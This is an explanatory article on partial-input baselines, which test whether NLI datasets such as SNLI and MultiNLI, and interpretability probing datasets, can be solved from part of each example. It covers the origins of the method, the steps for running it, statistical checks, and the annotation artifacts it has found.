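# Partial-input baselines: testing whether a dataset can be solved from part of each example

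## What a partial-input baseline tests

A partial-input baseline is a classifier trained and tested on examples with a chosen part removed. Many datasets in natural language processing combine two or more pieces of text in each example, such as a passage and a question about it, a story and its ending, or two sentences, one of which may follow from the other. The label should depend on how the pieces relate. If a classifier can predict the label well from one piece alone, a model can score well on the dataset without doing the intended task, so a high score is not good evidence of reading or reasoning. The method was developed mainly for natural language inference, and most of its vocabulary comes from that task. It is also relevant to interpretability research, where people train small classifiers on a neural network's internal activations to find out what the network represents.

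### Natural language inference and the making of SNLI

In natural language inference (NLI), called recognizing textual entailment in older papers, a system is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It takes the premise as true and usually assigns one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it might be either.

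*Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) illustrates the task with the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool." The label is entailment if the premise is "Two boys are swimming in the pool," contradiction if it is "Two women are swimming in the pool," and neutral if it is "Two girls are playing basketball." The neutral label is debatable, because the basketball premise rules out the swimming if both sentences describe the same scene, but a premise like "Two people are swimming in the pool" would clearly be neutral. Since the same hypothesis can take all three labels, nobody could pick the right one without the premise.

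Whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they describe the same scene. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, mostly avoided this problem by tying every pair of sentences to a photograph when they built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), the best-known NLI dataset. They took their premises from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions that crowd workers had written for some 30,000 photos. They then recruited about 2,500 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to write the hypotheses. A worker received a caption without the photo and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo (entailment),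 one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). This produced 570,152 pairs, far more than any comparable dataset had at the time. The three labels were almost equally common because the workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise.

As an example, the instructions paired the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" with "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the possible one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one. An FAQ page warned workers against reusing one sentence for many captions, which a few had done, so the team was aware of at least one kind of shortcut.

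They also checked the labels by having four more workers label each of about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set. A pair's final label was the one chosen by at least three of the five people, counting the original writer. About 98 percent of the checked pairs had such a majority, and all five people agreed on 58 percent. The data collection was careful by ordinary standards.

### A pattern that no single example shows

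*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SNLI in which a crowd worker wrote three hypotheses for the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock" as the entailed hypothesis, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" as the neutral one, and "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" as the contradiction.

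A quick way to write a hypothesis that must be true is to drop detail from the premise, so that a woman and two men become "at least three people". To write one that might be true, a writer can add a motive the premise doesn't mention, and to write a false one, add "not". These are all sensible ways to do the task, and the instructions didn't forbid them. But when thousands of hypotheses are written in the same few ways, vague wording, stated motives and negation become clues to the label, even with the premise hidden.

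Gururangan and colleagues use the term "annotation artifacts" for such patterns, which come from how a dataset was made and predict the label without being part of the intended task. They suspect that the worked example primed the workers, since "animals" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailed hypotheses in SNLI.

Negation is an awkward case because it is a natural way to contradict somebody. Potts still counts it as an artifact in *Natural Language Inference*, a set of Stanford course slides, because one could build a dataset in which negated hypotheses went with labels other than contradiction. Human readers would have no trouble with that dataset, but a model that had learned to equate "not" with contradiction would get examples wrong.

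Reading examples one at a time may not reveal that part of the input predicts the label. One pair in SNLI has the premise "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" and the hypothesis "The man is sleeping". All five annotators correctly labelled it a contradiction. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports that "sleeping" occurs 108 times in SNLI hypotheses, with the label contradiction in 88 percent of cases. The premises are photo captions, which mostly describe people doing things, and nearly all of those things are impossible while asleep. A reviewer could approve all 108 labels individually without noticing that the word predicts the label.

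*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) attributes this to people reasoning about examples one at a time, while learning algorithms pick up whatever recurs across a large set. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts don't make any particular example incorrect. The problem is the mix of examples. Adding annotators would not help, because agreement between annotators measures whether a label is right given both sentences, and these labels are right.

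### The logic of the test

On a clean dataset, a classifier that gets only the hypothesis should do no better than the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label. This baseline is about 34 percent on SNLI's test set, where the three labels are nearly balanced. On SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), a smaller NLI dataset, it is 56.7 percent because more than half of the pairs are neutral. Tsuchiya's hypothesis-only classifier also scored 56.7 percent on SICK. It beat the 33 percent expected from random guessing only because it answered "neutral" almost every time.

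Let y be the label and h the hypothesis. With no input, the best guess is the label with the largest P(y), and its accuracy is max P(y), the majority baseline. Given the hypothesis, the best guess is the label with the largest P(y | h), and its accuracy is the average of max P(y | h) over all the hypotheses in the data. This average is never below the majority baseline. The two are equal when the most frequent label is a best guess for every hypothesis, for example when label and hypothesis are statistically independent. So if a hypothesis-only classifier beats the majority baseline on fresh test examples by more than chance would explain, the hypotheses carry information about the labels.

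The definition of the task does not guarantee that a dataset meets this requirement. Tsuchiya's example of the swimming children shows that the task needs both sentences, but in a particular collection of pairs, certain hypotheses can still tend to occur with certain labels. In SNLI, each caption came with one hypothesis per label, so a classifier given only the premise would have almost nothing to learn from. The procedure did not ensure that each kind of hypothesis appeared equally often under each label, so a classifier could still learn from the hypothesis alone.

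Tsuchiya frames the check as a statistical hypothesis test but reverses the usual convention. His null hypothesis is that the label can be determined without the premise, which should be impossible, and he keeps it when the hypothesis-only classifier does significantly better than the majority baseline. Most statisticians would take "no better than the majority baseline" as the null and reject it in the same circumstances, reaching the same conclusion about the data.

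Poliak and colleagues argue that interesting inference should depend on both premise and hypothesis, and call this a "necessary, or at least desired condition" of the task. They do not propose a sufficient condition. A dataset that fails the test has a known defect, but passing does not rule out other defects.

The hedge in "at least desired" allows for background knowledge. Some hypotheses are true whatever the premise, such as "Paris is the capital of France", an example that Poliak and colleagues take from earlier work on entailment. A classifier that labels it correctly without a premise may be relying on a fact about the world, which they say might be a justifiable part of language understanding, though not in the spirit of NLI. A classifier that associates "sleeping" with contradiction has instead learned how Mechanical Turk workers wrote captions. Both kinds of learning raise accuracy,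 so accuracy alone doesn't show which one the classifier relied on.

### Where the method came from

People worried about how hard NLI data were well before 2018. Poliak and colleagues note that in 2009 Bill MacCartney ran a simple bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and grammar, on the test sets of the first Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges to compare their difficulty. By this measure, the second set was roughly 4 percent easier than the first and the third roughly 9 percent easier. His model was crude, but it still used the full input, comparing words from both sentences. Later work removed part of the input. By 2017 researchers had found that they could choose the right ending for a short story without reading the story, which Poliak and colleagues name as their inspiration, and that a model could answer many questions about images without the image.

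Leonid Keselman, a student, may have been the first to notice that hypothesis-only models do surprisingly well on SNLI. Potts credits him with the observation, which he made in an unpublished 2016 project for the Stanford course. In 2018 three groups independently reported the same thing, using quite different methods. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that works from words and pairs of adjacent words. Tsuchiya used naive Bayes, an old and very simple statistical method, on single words. Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network that encodes the whole hypothesis, and ran it on ten datasets. From the hypotheses alone, all three classifiers got between 63 and 69 percent of SNLI's test labels right, about twice the majority baseline. Because the methods differ so much, it is hard to attribute the result to a quirk of one model.

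The signal could have been detected from the start. One of the classifiers in the 2015 SNLI paper had every word and word pair in the hypothesis among its features. Bowman and colleagues reported that removing all the features tied to particular words lowered accuracy from 78.2 to 50.4 percent, and they took the strength of such features as a sign that the classifier was learning to recognize things like explicit negation. None of their reported comparisons tested the hypothesis features alone. Samuel Bowman, the paper's first author, also co-wrote *Annotation Artifacts* three years later.

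### Why probes need the same test

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of an input from a network's activations, which are the values the network's intermediate layers compute while processing that input. The probe is a classifier, or a regressor if the property is a number. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a network that labels the sentiment of a text. Researchers can feed it a text, record the activations at one layer, and train a probe to predict each word's part of speech from them. If the probe does well, people usually conclude that the network has learned something about parts of speech.

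A probing experiment uses a set of labelled texts called the probing dataset. In Belinkov's notation, it consists of pairs (x, z), where x is a text and z is the property being probed. The network turns x into activations f_l(x) at layer l, and the probe g predicts z from them. Belinkov points out that the probe's score depends on the probing dataset as well as on the network and the probe, and that hardly anyone had studied the dataset's effect.

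The activations a probe reads come from the text, so if a surface cue in the text gives the label away, the activations will very likely carry that cue and the probe can learn it. Suppose someone wants to know whether a language model represents truth, collects true and false statements, and writes most of the false ones by inserting "not". A probe could separate the two groups almost perfectly even if the network doesn't represent truth, because the network probably registers the word "not". Belinkov cites several studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information even from networks with random, untrained weights.

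Belinkov asks whether a probe accuracy of 87.8 is high or low, and a majority baseline gives only part of the answer. Beating it shows that the activations contain a signal, but that signal could come from a word like "not". The probe should also be compared with a text-only baseline, a classifier trained on all or part of the probing dataset's raw text with no access to activations. This is like the hypothesis-only test, except that the researcher withholds the network instead of the premise. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if its accuracy beats both the majority class and a classifier trained on the text of the prompt.

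In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-examined four influential probing studies, which had claimed that language models represent geography, the state of an Othello board, the truth of statements and the demographics of their users. Garg compared the probe scores with what the input text alone could predict. Some of the claims held up, but for others the text accounted for most of the score.

The analogy with NLI is limited because an ideal hypothesis does not reveal the label on its own, while the text in a probing dataset must contain the answer in some form. Activations cannot hold more information about a property than the input they come from, so a powerful enough classifier given the full text could always match the probe. A text-only baseline is therefore informative only if it is simple or sees only part of the text, and the researcher has to decide beforehand which cues are too easy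 to count.

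## How to run a partial-input baseline

Feng and colleagues describe the method in four steps: decide which part of the input to use, reduce every training and test example to that part, train a model from scratch on the reduced training set, and test it on the reduced test set. The method is not hard to program, and it takes little computing with a simple classifier. But each step involves choices, and some can shift the score enough to change the conclusion about the dataset.

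### Choosing the part

Text that someone wrote with the label already in mind, like the hypotheses in SNLI, is the obvious part to test. In other datasets it is less clear where a cue might be, so it makes sense to test each part in turn. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, did this for bAbI, a set of twenty question-answering tasks whose short passages and questions come from templates. On task 2, a model given only the question got 17 percent right, while one given only the passage got 86 percent, so testing only the questions would have missed the problem. On task 18, the question alone was enough for 91 percent, two points below the full input.

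The part given to the model can be smaller than a whole field. Kaushik and Lipton also tried giving a model only the last sentence of a twenty-sentence passage. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) kept all the words but shuffled them. They used COPA, a dataset in which a model reads about an event and picks the more likely cause or effect from two sentences. For the event "The host cancelled the party", the two possible causes became "She would she catch the worried flu" and "She had was she the certain flu". RoBERTa, a pretrained language encoder, still picked the right answer 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

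Kavumba and colleagues take a high score on scrambled sentences as a sign of superficial cues in the data. This is weaker evidence than a high hypothesis-only score, because a person can often work out what a scrambled sentence meant and then reason about it normally. A high partial-input score is evidence of shortcuts only if the task requires what the researcher removed.

### Withholding the rest

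The simplest way to withhold part of an input is to delete it. Poliak and colleagues modified a network that normally encodes a premise and a hypothesis so that it encoded only the hypothesis. Deletion leaves no trace of the premise and works with any classifier that accepts a single text, but not with a network that expects two inputs or a task whose answer is in the deleted text.

Kaushik and Lipton wanted to leave their reading-comprehension networks unchanged, so for the passage-only runs they kept each passage with its own answer but gave it a random question. The network still gets a real question of normal length and wording, but the question isn't relevant to the passage. Because the full-input run uses the same architecture, a difference between the two scores can't come from a change in architecture.

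The drawback is that the network has to learn to ignore the question. With little training data it may fail to do so, and the score will then be too low. The random questions also have to be unrelated to the passages they are paired with, and in a dataset with only a few passages, some will be about the right passage by chance. Drawing new random questions on every pass through the training data helps keep the network from memorizing particular pairings.

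Neither method works for a question-only test on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, where a model answers by marking a span of words in the passage. Without a passage there is nothing to mark, and a random passage usually won't contain the answer. Kaushik and Lipton instead built artificial passages by putting the answers to all the relevant questions in random order and filling the gaps with random words. A network trained on these passages found the exact answer 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.7 percent on the real ones.

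They conclude that SQuAD is unusually well designed, but 0.6 percent is suspiciously low. A SQuAD paragraph usually has only a handful of questions, so a network that had only learned to find the planted answers and pick one at random would have scored far higher. The network apparently couldn't distinguish the answers from the filler, and if so, the score depends partly on the artificial passages. A more informative version would give the network a list of candidate answers and compare its score with that of a random pick from the list.

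### Why the model has to be new

The model for a partial-input baseline should be trained on the partial input. Taking a model already trained on full examples and blanking out the premises in the test set can greatly underestimate how much the hypotheses reveal. *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) tested models this way on SNLI. The accuracy of BERT, another pretrained encoder, fell from 90.6 percent with both sentences to 45.7 percent without the premises, and RoBERTa's fell from 91.9 to 45.3 percent. When trained on hypotheses alone, BERT reached 70.1 percent (Feng and colleagues) and RoBERTa reached 71.9 percent (Kavumba and colleagues). Measured above chance, the accuracy with blanked premises was only about a third as high.

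Researchers have to train a new model for the baseline, and reduce the training and test sets in the same way, because a full-input model was not trained on examples without a premise and nothing in its training determines how it should handle them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be in image recognition. Their network classified 76.7 percent of ordinary ImageNet photos correctly, but only 0.5 percent when they replaced a random 90 percent of each photo's pixels with an average colour. New networks trained on photos altered in the same way reached 63.5 percent. So more than four fifths of the drop came from the unfamiliar look of the photos rather than from lost information.

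Blanking the premise in the test set measures how a particular model behaves when the premise is missing. Huang and Zhu read the large drops for BERT and RoBERTa as a sign of robustness, since neither model does well from the hypothesis alone. But a model could do badly with a blank premise and still rely on cues in the hypothesis when a premise is present. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) uses counterfactual versions of the examples to test whether full-input models do this.

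A baseline trained "from scratch" can start from a pretrained model, as long as that model has not seen the dataset's full examples. Feng and colleagues started from BERT, which had already learned a great deal about English.

### Choosing a classifier

A bag-of-words model can learn that "sleeping" goes with contradiction, and a fine-tuned encoder can also learn cues that depend on word order or phrasing. The table compares classifiers of increasing strength on the same data. The weakest are from *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), which collected words that occur with one label more than half the time and trained a small neural network to predict the label from those words. It then did the same with patterns of up to three words that may have gaps between them, such as "There … no". The results for the strongest classifier, RoBERTa, are from *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced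 a dataset that people wrote to fool NLI models and also tested RoBERTa on older datasets. The last column is for MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with premises from more varied sources, including fiction, letters and telephone speech.

| Hypothesis-only classifier | Source | SNLI (%) | MultiNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority baseline) | Gururangan and colleagues | 34.3 | 35.4 |
| Single words | Liu and colleagues | 60.2 | 49.8 |
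| Short word patterns | Liu and colleagues | 64.4 | 52.9 |
| fastText (words and word pairs) | Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0 | 53.9 |
| BiLSTM (reads the sentence in both directions) | Poliak and colleagues | 69.0 | 55.5 |
| BERT | Feng and colleagues | 70.1 | – |
| RoBERTa | *Adversarial NLI* | 71.8 | 62.0 |

The choice of model hardly matters on SNLI, because even single words help predict the label, and fastText and stronger models score within five points of each other. It matters more on MultiNLI, where fastText beats the majority baseline by 18.5 points and RoBERTa beats it by 26.6. Some of that difference may come from extra data, since this RoBERTa was trained on the hypotheses of both datasets.

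A weak classifier can also miss a leak completely. FrameNet Plus (FN+) is an NLI dataset in which each hypothesis repeats the premise with one word replaced by a supposed paraphrase. Poliak and colleagues found few words in it that reveal the label, yet their BiLSTM still beat the majority baseline. They suspect the BiLSTM learned to recognize bad grammar, because many of the hypotheses that don't follow from their premise read like "That is the way the system creations". Every word in that sentence is ordinary, so a classifier that only counts single words would have little evidence of the label.

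For this reason, a report of a low score should name the strongest classifier that the researchers tried. A low score from fastText is much weaker evidence than a low score from a fine-tuned encoder, and neither proves that there is nothing to find. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a study of NLI data written by language models, skipped hyperparameter tuning because its aim was only to find out whether a hypothesis-only model could do well. That is fine when the score is high, since tuning could only have raised it, but when the score is low, the partial-input model should get as much tuning as the full-input model did.

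The simple classifiers are still worth running, because they are quick and it is easy to see what they have learned. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, used both a simple classifier and a fine-tuned language model on VSI-Bench, a benchmark of questions about videos of indoor scenes, with the videos withheld. The simple classifier was a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, and it trained in seconds on an ordinary processor. On questions about the size of an object, it relied almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object in the training questions. Dishwashers, for example, barely vary in size, so their average size is enough to answer without the video. The language model took 36 minutes on a high-end graphics card, and it was not as easy to see what it had relied on, but it needed no hand-made features.

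When the baseline uses a large pretrained model, it also helps to record the model's score before training it on the dataset. Brown and colleagues' language model, Qwen2-7B, scored 24.7 on VSI-Bench without training and 42.7 after training on the text of other questions. The 18-point difference comes from patterns in the benchmark, while the starting score reflects guessing and what the model had learned about rooms and furniture in pretraining. Some researchers prompt a model with the reduced example but don't train it, so they can't tell what patterns it could learn from the dataset.

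Very high scores need checking as well. Kavumba and colleagues report 90.1 percent for a hypothesis-only RoBERTa on MultiNLI and conclude that the dataset has far more cues than previously thought. Their score is 28 points above the figure in *Adversarial NLI* and less than a point below what RoBERTa gets there with both sentences. Their SNLI score agrees with other published results. The simplest explanation is that the MultiNLI input included the premises, though this can't be confirmed from the paper. Swapping the premises between test examples and rerunning the trained classifier is a quick test for such a mistake. If the classifier's input contains only the hypothesis, no predictions will change.

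### Splitting the data

The method requires separate training and test sets, but many recent benchmarks come with only a test set. Brown and colleagues handle this with cross-validation. They divide the test questions into five groups, train a model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat with a new model until they have tested on every group. This way, each question is answered by a model that did not train on it.

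The same sentence can end up in both the training and test sets. SciTail, an NLI dataset made from science questions, can use one sentence as the hypothesis for several premises. Suppose "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes" appears in training with the label entailment, and again in the test set with a different premise. A hypothesis-only classifier can get the second pair right by memorizing the first, without learning anything general about how entailed sentences differ from others. Splitting the data by source prevents this, because all examples that share a sentence, passage, image or template go into the same set. Keeping templates together matters especially for text-only baselines on probing datasets, where researchers often generate thousands of statements from a few templates.

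In VSI-Bench, several questions are about the same scene. The random forest scored 43.0 when Brown and colleagues split the questions at random and 38.8 when they kept questions about the same scene together. Guessing the most frequent answer for each type of question scores 34.0, so nearly half of the forest's advantage came from training on other questions about the same scene. With the same change, the language model's improvement from training fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

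Brown and colleagues recommend reporting scores on both the official split and a split by source, which makes sense because the two scores measure different things. If a benchmark comes with an official split, every model trained on it can exploit overlap between the training and test sets, so the score on that split measures how far the benchmark can be gamed as it stands. The score on a split by source is better evidence that the wording itself reveals the label and would also do so in new examples.

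Annotators are another kind of source, since each has habits of phrasing. *Adversarial NLI* set aside some test examples by people who had written nothing in the training set. It reports that full-input models did about as well on these as on the whole test set, and concludes that the models "do not over-rely on annotator's writing styles". But after training on the full dataset, RoBERTa scored 53.7 percent on the whole test set and 49.7 percent on the new writers' examples. Before training on any of the dataset, it had scored 31.1 and 31.4 percent. Since the new writers' examples were no harder to begin with, at least part of the four-point gap probably comes from familiarity with the other writers.

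### Judging the score

Let a be the accuracy of the partial-input baseline and m the majority baseline, both as fractions. Two numbers summarize the result:

gain = a − m

share of possible gain = (a − m) / (1 − m)

The gain is the improvement over the majority baseline, and the share is the gain divided by the largest possible gain. The share is 0 for a classifier that matches the majority baseline and 1 for a perfect classifier.

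On SNLI, the BiLSTM of Poliak and colleagues scored 69.00 percent against a majority baseline of 34.28 percent. It gained 34.72 points out of a possible 65.72, or 53 percent of the possible gain. On FN+, the same network scored 61.11 percent against a majority baseline of 57.48 percent. It gained 3.63 points out of a possible 42.52, or 9 percent. SNLI's labels are therefore far easier to predict from the hypotheses alone than FN+'s, even though the raw accuracies look fairly similar.

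Comparing the accuracy a with 1/k, where k is the number of labels, is misleading on unbalanced data like SICK, and even more so on Add-one RTE, a two-label dataset about adjectives. The BiLSTM scored 85.27 percent there, exactly the majority baseline, because it gave every example the same label. Measured against 50 percent, that score would be a share of 71 percent and a worse leak than SNLI's. The majority baseline also has to come from the same examples as the accuracy. On SciTail, the BiLSTM scored 66.56 percent on both the development and test sets, but its gain was 16.18 points on the development set and 6.52 on the test set, because the majority label was less common in the development set.

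Poliak and colleagues instead report the gain divided by m, which is 101 percent for SNLI and 6 percent for FN+. These figures are hard to compare because their maximum depends on the dataset. On FN+, even a perfect classifier would reach only 74 percent by this measure. The share of possible gain avoids this problem, but it assumes that 100 percent accuracy is achievable, which it usually isn't when labels are noisy. Replacing the 1 with the accuracy of the best full-input model gives a more realistic comparison. The best published accuracy on SNLI at the time was 89.3 percent, and the hypothesis-only model achieved 63 percent of that improvement over the majority baseline.

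### Chance and mistakes

A test set is a sample, so a small gain over the majority baseline may be due to chance. If the test examples are independent, the standard error of the accuracy is √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the accuracy and n is the number of test examples. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of a. SNLI's test set has about 10,000 pairs, so a partial-input baseline with 69 percent accuracy has a standard error of √(0.69 × 0.31 / 10,000), or 0.0046. The interval runs from 68.1 to 69.9 percent, well above the majority baseline of 34.3 percent.

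FN+ needs more care because the gain is only 3.63 points, from a majority baseline of 57.48 percent to an accuracy of 61.11 percent. The confidence interval excludes the baseline only if the test set has more than about 700 pairs. FN+ has about 150,000 pairs in total, so even one percent of them would be enough. Many probing datasets are much smaller. With 200 test examples, the interval would extend almost seven points either way, and a gain of this size would mean very little.

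The classifier and the majority baseline are evaluated on the same examples, so they can be compared more precisely. Let b be the number of examples that only the classifier gets right, c the number that only the majority baseline gets right, and n the total number of examples. The classifier's gain in accuracy is (b − c)/n. If the classifier had no real advantage, b and c would differ only as much as heads and tails do in b + c tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test checks whether they differ by more than that.

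Both calculations treat the examples as independent. If twenty questions are about one video, they give less information than twenty questions about different videos, and the interval above will be too narrow. A safer interval comes from resampling whole videos, or whatever source the examples share, and recomputing the accuracy each time.

The interval also leaves out variation between training runs. To account for this variation, Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each version of their data. Brown and colleagues' VSI-Bench score hardly moved between runs. On CV-Bench, another visual benchmark, their improvement from training ranged from about 13 to 18 points depending on the run and on how they grouped the questions, so someone who trained only once could have reported either figure.

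Shuffling the labels is a useful check on the whole procedure. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels across the entire dataset, so that each is as common as before but has nothing to do with the text, and then reruns everything, including feature extraction and tuning. The classifier should now do no better than the majority baseline, and on unbalanced data it may do worse. If it consistently does better, the procedure has a fault. The researcher may have kept the version of the model that scored best on the test set, or a feature may contain the answer. Brown and colleagues left some features out of their random forest because computing them involved looking up a statistic using the correct answer to the question being tested. They suggest checking directly that changing the labels of held-out questions doesn't change any of those questions' features.

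With a fast classifier, repeated shuffling also provides a significance test that doesn't depend on a formula. If 99 shuffled runs all score below the real one, the p-value is 1/100. With a fine-tuned encoder, only a few runs are usually practical, but they are enough to catch a serious mistake.

Ordinary label shuffling does not detect sentences that occur in both the training and test sets, because each copy gets its own random label, so remembering the training label doesn't help predict the test label. To measure the effect of this overlap, the researcher can give all copies of a sentence the same random label. Any accuracy above the majority baseline that chance doesn't explain must then come from remembered sentences.

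## What hypothesis-only classifiers found in inference data

In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues trained a fastText classifier on the hypotheses alone of SNLI and MultiNLI, then the two largest NLI datasets, and found shortcuts in both. The classifier scored 67.0 percent on SNLI, about twice the majority baseline. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9 percent on the "matched" test set, which has the same genres as the training data, and 52.3 percent on the "mismatched" test set, which has other genres. The majority baseline is about 35 percent on both MultiNLI test sets. Because accuracy fell by less than two points when the genres changed, most of the cues probably come from how people write hypotheses rather than from the subject matter. Two other classifiers, one of them a neural NLI model given no premise, had similar results.

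The paper describes this as classifying two thirds of SNLI and more than half of MultiNLI using artifacts. Those shares are too high, because some of the answers would have been right by luck. The fastText classifier achieved 50 percent of the possible gain over the majority baseline on SNLI, and 29 and 26 percent on the MultiNLI test sets.

### The cues to each label

To find out which words give the label away, Gururangan and colleagues ranked them by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

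PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

PMI is zero if the word and the label are independent, and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. A rare word can get a high PMI by accident, so they first added 100 to every count. A word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, then has counts of 105, 100 and 100 for the three labels and hardly stands out.

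Entailed hypotheses tend to contain generic words. Workers wrote "animal" for a dog, "instrument" for a guitar and "outdoors" for a beach, and they replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least". Neutral hypotheses contain modifiers like "tall" and "sad", superlatives like "favorite", and clauses that give a cause or a purpose. Contradictions contain "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". They also contain "sleeping" and "naked"; "naked" contradicts any caption that mentions clothes. "Cat" is another cue to contradiction, probably because many of the photos show dogs.

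Combinations of words can predict the label better than single words. Liu and colleagues found that 96.4 percent of the SNLI hypotheses containing "A human" are entailments, while 99.7 percent of those containing "tall human" are neutral. The generic noun suggests the writer was removing detail, and the adjective shows the writer was adding it. MultiNLI's cues are weaker, especially for entailment. Among common words, the best cue to entailment in SNLI is "outdoors", with 78.8 percent of the hypotheses containing it labeled entailment. The best in MultiNLI is "Several", with 54.7 percent. Negation is still a strong cue in MultiNLI, where 92.4 percent of hypotheses with "There are no" are contradictions.

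More recent studies of SNLI have found the same negation cue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that "nobody is" occurs only in contradictions. For example, a worker turned "A boy in a large pool" into "Nobody is in a pool". In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model was also most confident about contradictions with words like "not" and "nobody". For entailment, the same analysis lists "specific nouns matching premise" as the model's main cue, which is harder to believe because the model never sees the premise and so can't match nouns against it.

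Length is another cue. In SNLI the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60 percent of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with at most 5 are entailed. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that many workers wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the caption. In line with this, 8.8 percent of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the others. A hypothesis-only classifier can't check for this overlap, but it can learn that short hypotheses are often entailed. Length matters less in MultiNLI, possibly because its genres are more varied.

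### Whether the instructions caused them

Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions' example about two dogs primed annotators with more than the words "animals" and "outdoors". The entailed sentence in that example also omits the number of dogs, and the neutral one includes a purpose clause, "to catch a stick".

The example of a false sentence, "The pets are sitting on a couch", also seems to have influenced what annotators wrote. In a large sample of SNLI's training data, Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, counted 477 hypotheses with "couch", and 81 percent of them were contradictions.

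But priming can't be the whole explanation, because negation and sleeping are among the strongest cues in the dataset, and the example contains neither. Gururangan and colleagues also point out that "outdoors" is a natural word for describing personal photos. It's hard to know how much a better example would have helped without giving one group of workers a different example and comparing the two groups' hypotheses.

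### Ten datasets compared

If the cues come from people writing sentences to fit a label, datasets made in other ways should have fewer cues. Poliak and colleagues tested this on ten datasets, which they divided into three groups. In "elicited" datasets, people wrote a hypothesis for a given premise and label. In "judged" datasets, people only labeled existing sentence pairs, mostly produced by an automatic procedure. "Recast" datasets are automatic conversions of data from other language tasks.

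The table gives the results of their hypothesis-only BiLSTM. Accuracies are for the test sets, except the hypothesis-only and majority figures for MultiNLI, which are for the matched development set. The last column gives the best full-input result published by then.

| Group | Dataset | Pairs (approx.) | Hypothesis-only (%) | Majority (%) | Share of possible gain (%) | Best full-input (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
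| Elicited | SNLI | 550,000 | 69.0 | 34.3 | 53 | 89.3 |
| Elicited | MultiNLI | 425,000 | 55.5 | 35.5 | 31 | 80.6 |
| Judged | JOCI | 30,000 | 62.6 | 57.3 | 13 | – |
| Judged | SciTail | 25,000 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 16 | 77.3 |
| Judged | SICK | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 0 | 84.6 |
| Judged | MPE | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 0 | 56.3 |
| Judged | ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 0 | 92.2 |
| Recast | SPR | 150,000 | 86.6 | 65.4 | 61 | 80.6 |
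| Recast | FN+ | 150,000 | 61.1 | 57.5 | 9 | 80.5 |
| Recast | DPR | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 49.5 |

The BiLSTM beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets. On the other four, it gave every example the same label. The paper prints the same accuracy for SciTail's development and test sets, which could be a coincidence but seems more likely to be a copying error. If either figure is right, the BiLSTM beat the majority baseline on that set.

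The largest share is on SPR (Semantic Proto-Roles), a recast dataset about the part that a person or thing plays in an event. Its hypotheses come from templates like "X was sentient" or "X was aware of the dismissing", so nobody wrote them to fit a label. The hypothesis-only BiLSTM scored six points higher than the best published full-input model. This comparison slightly overstates the BiLSTM's performance, since nobody had yet improved on the original full-input baseline.

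Part of SPR's leak comes from the templates. The sixteen properties are equally common in the development set, and some are nearly always true or always false of the things they're applied to. By the paper's breakdown, giving the most frequent label for each property would score 74.9 percent, compared with 65.3 percent for giving one label throughout. The BiLSTM scored 86.2 percent, so nearly half of its gain over the single-label baseline could have come from recognizing the property alone.

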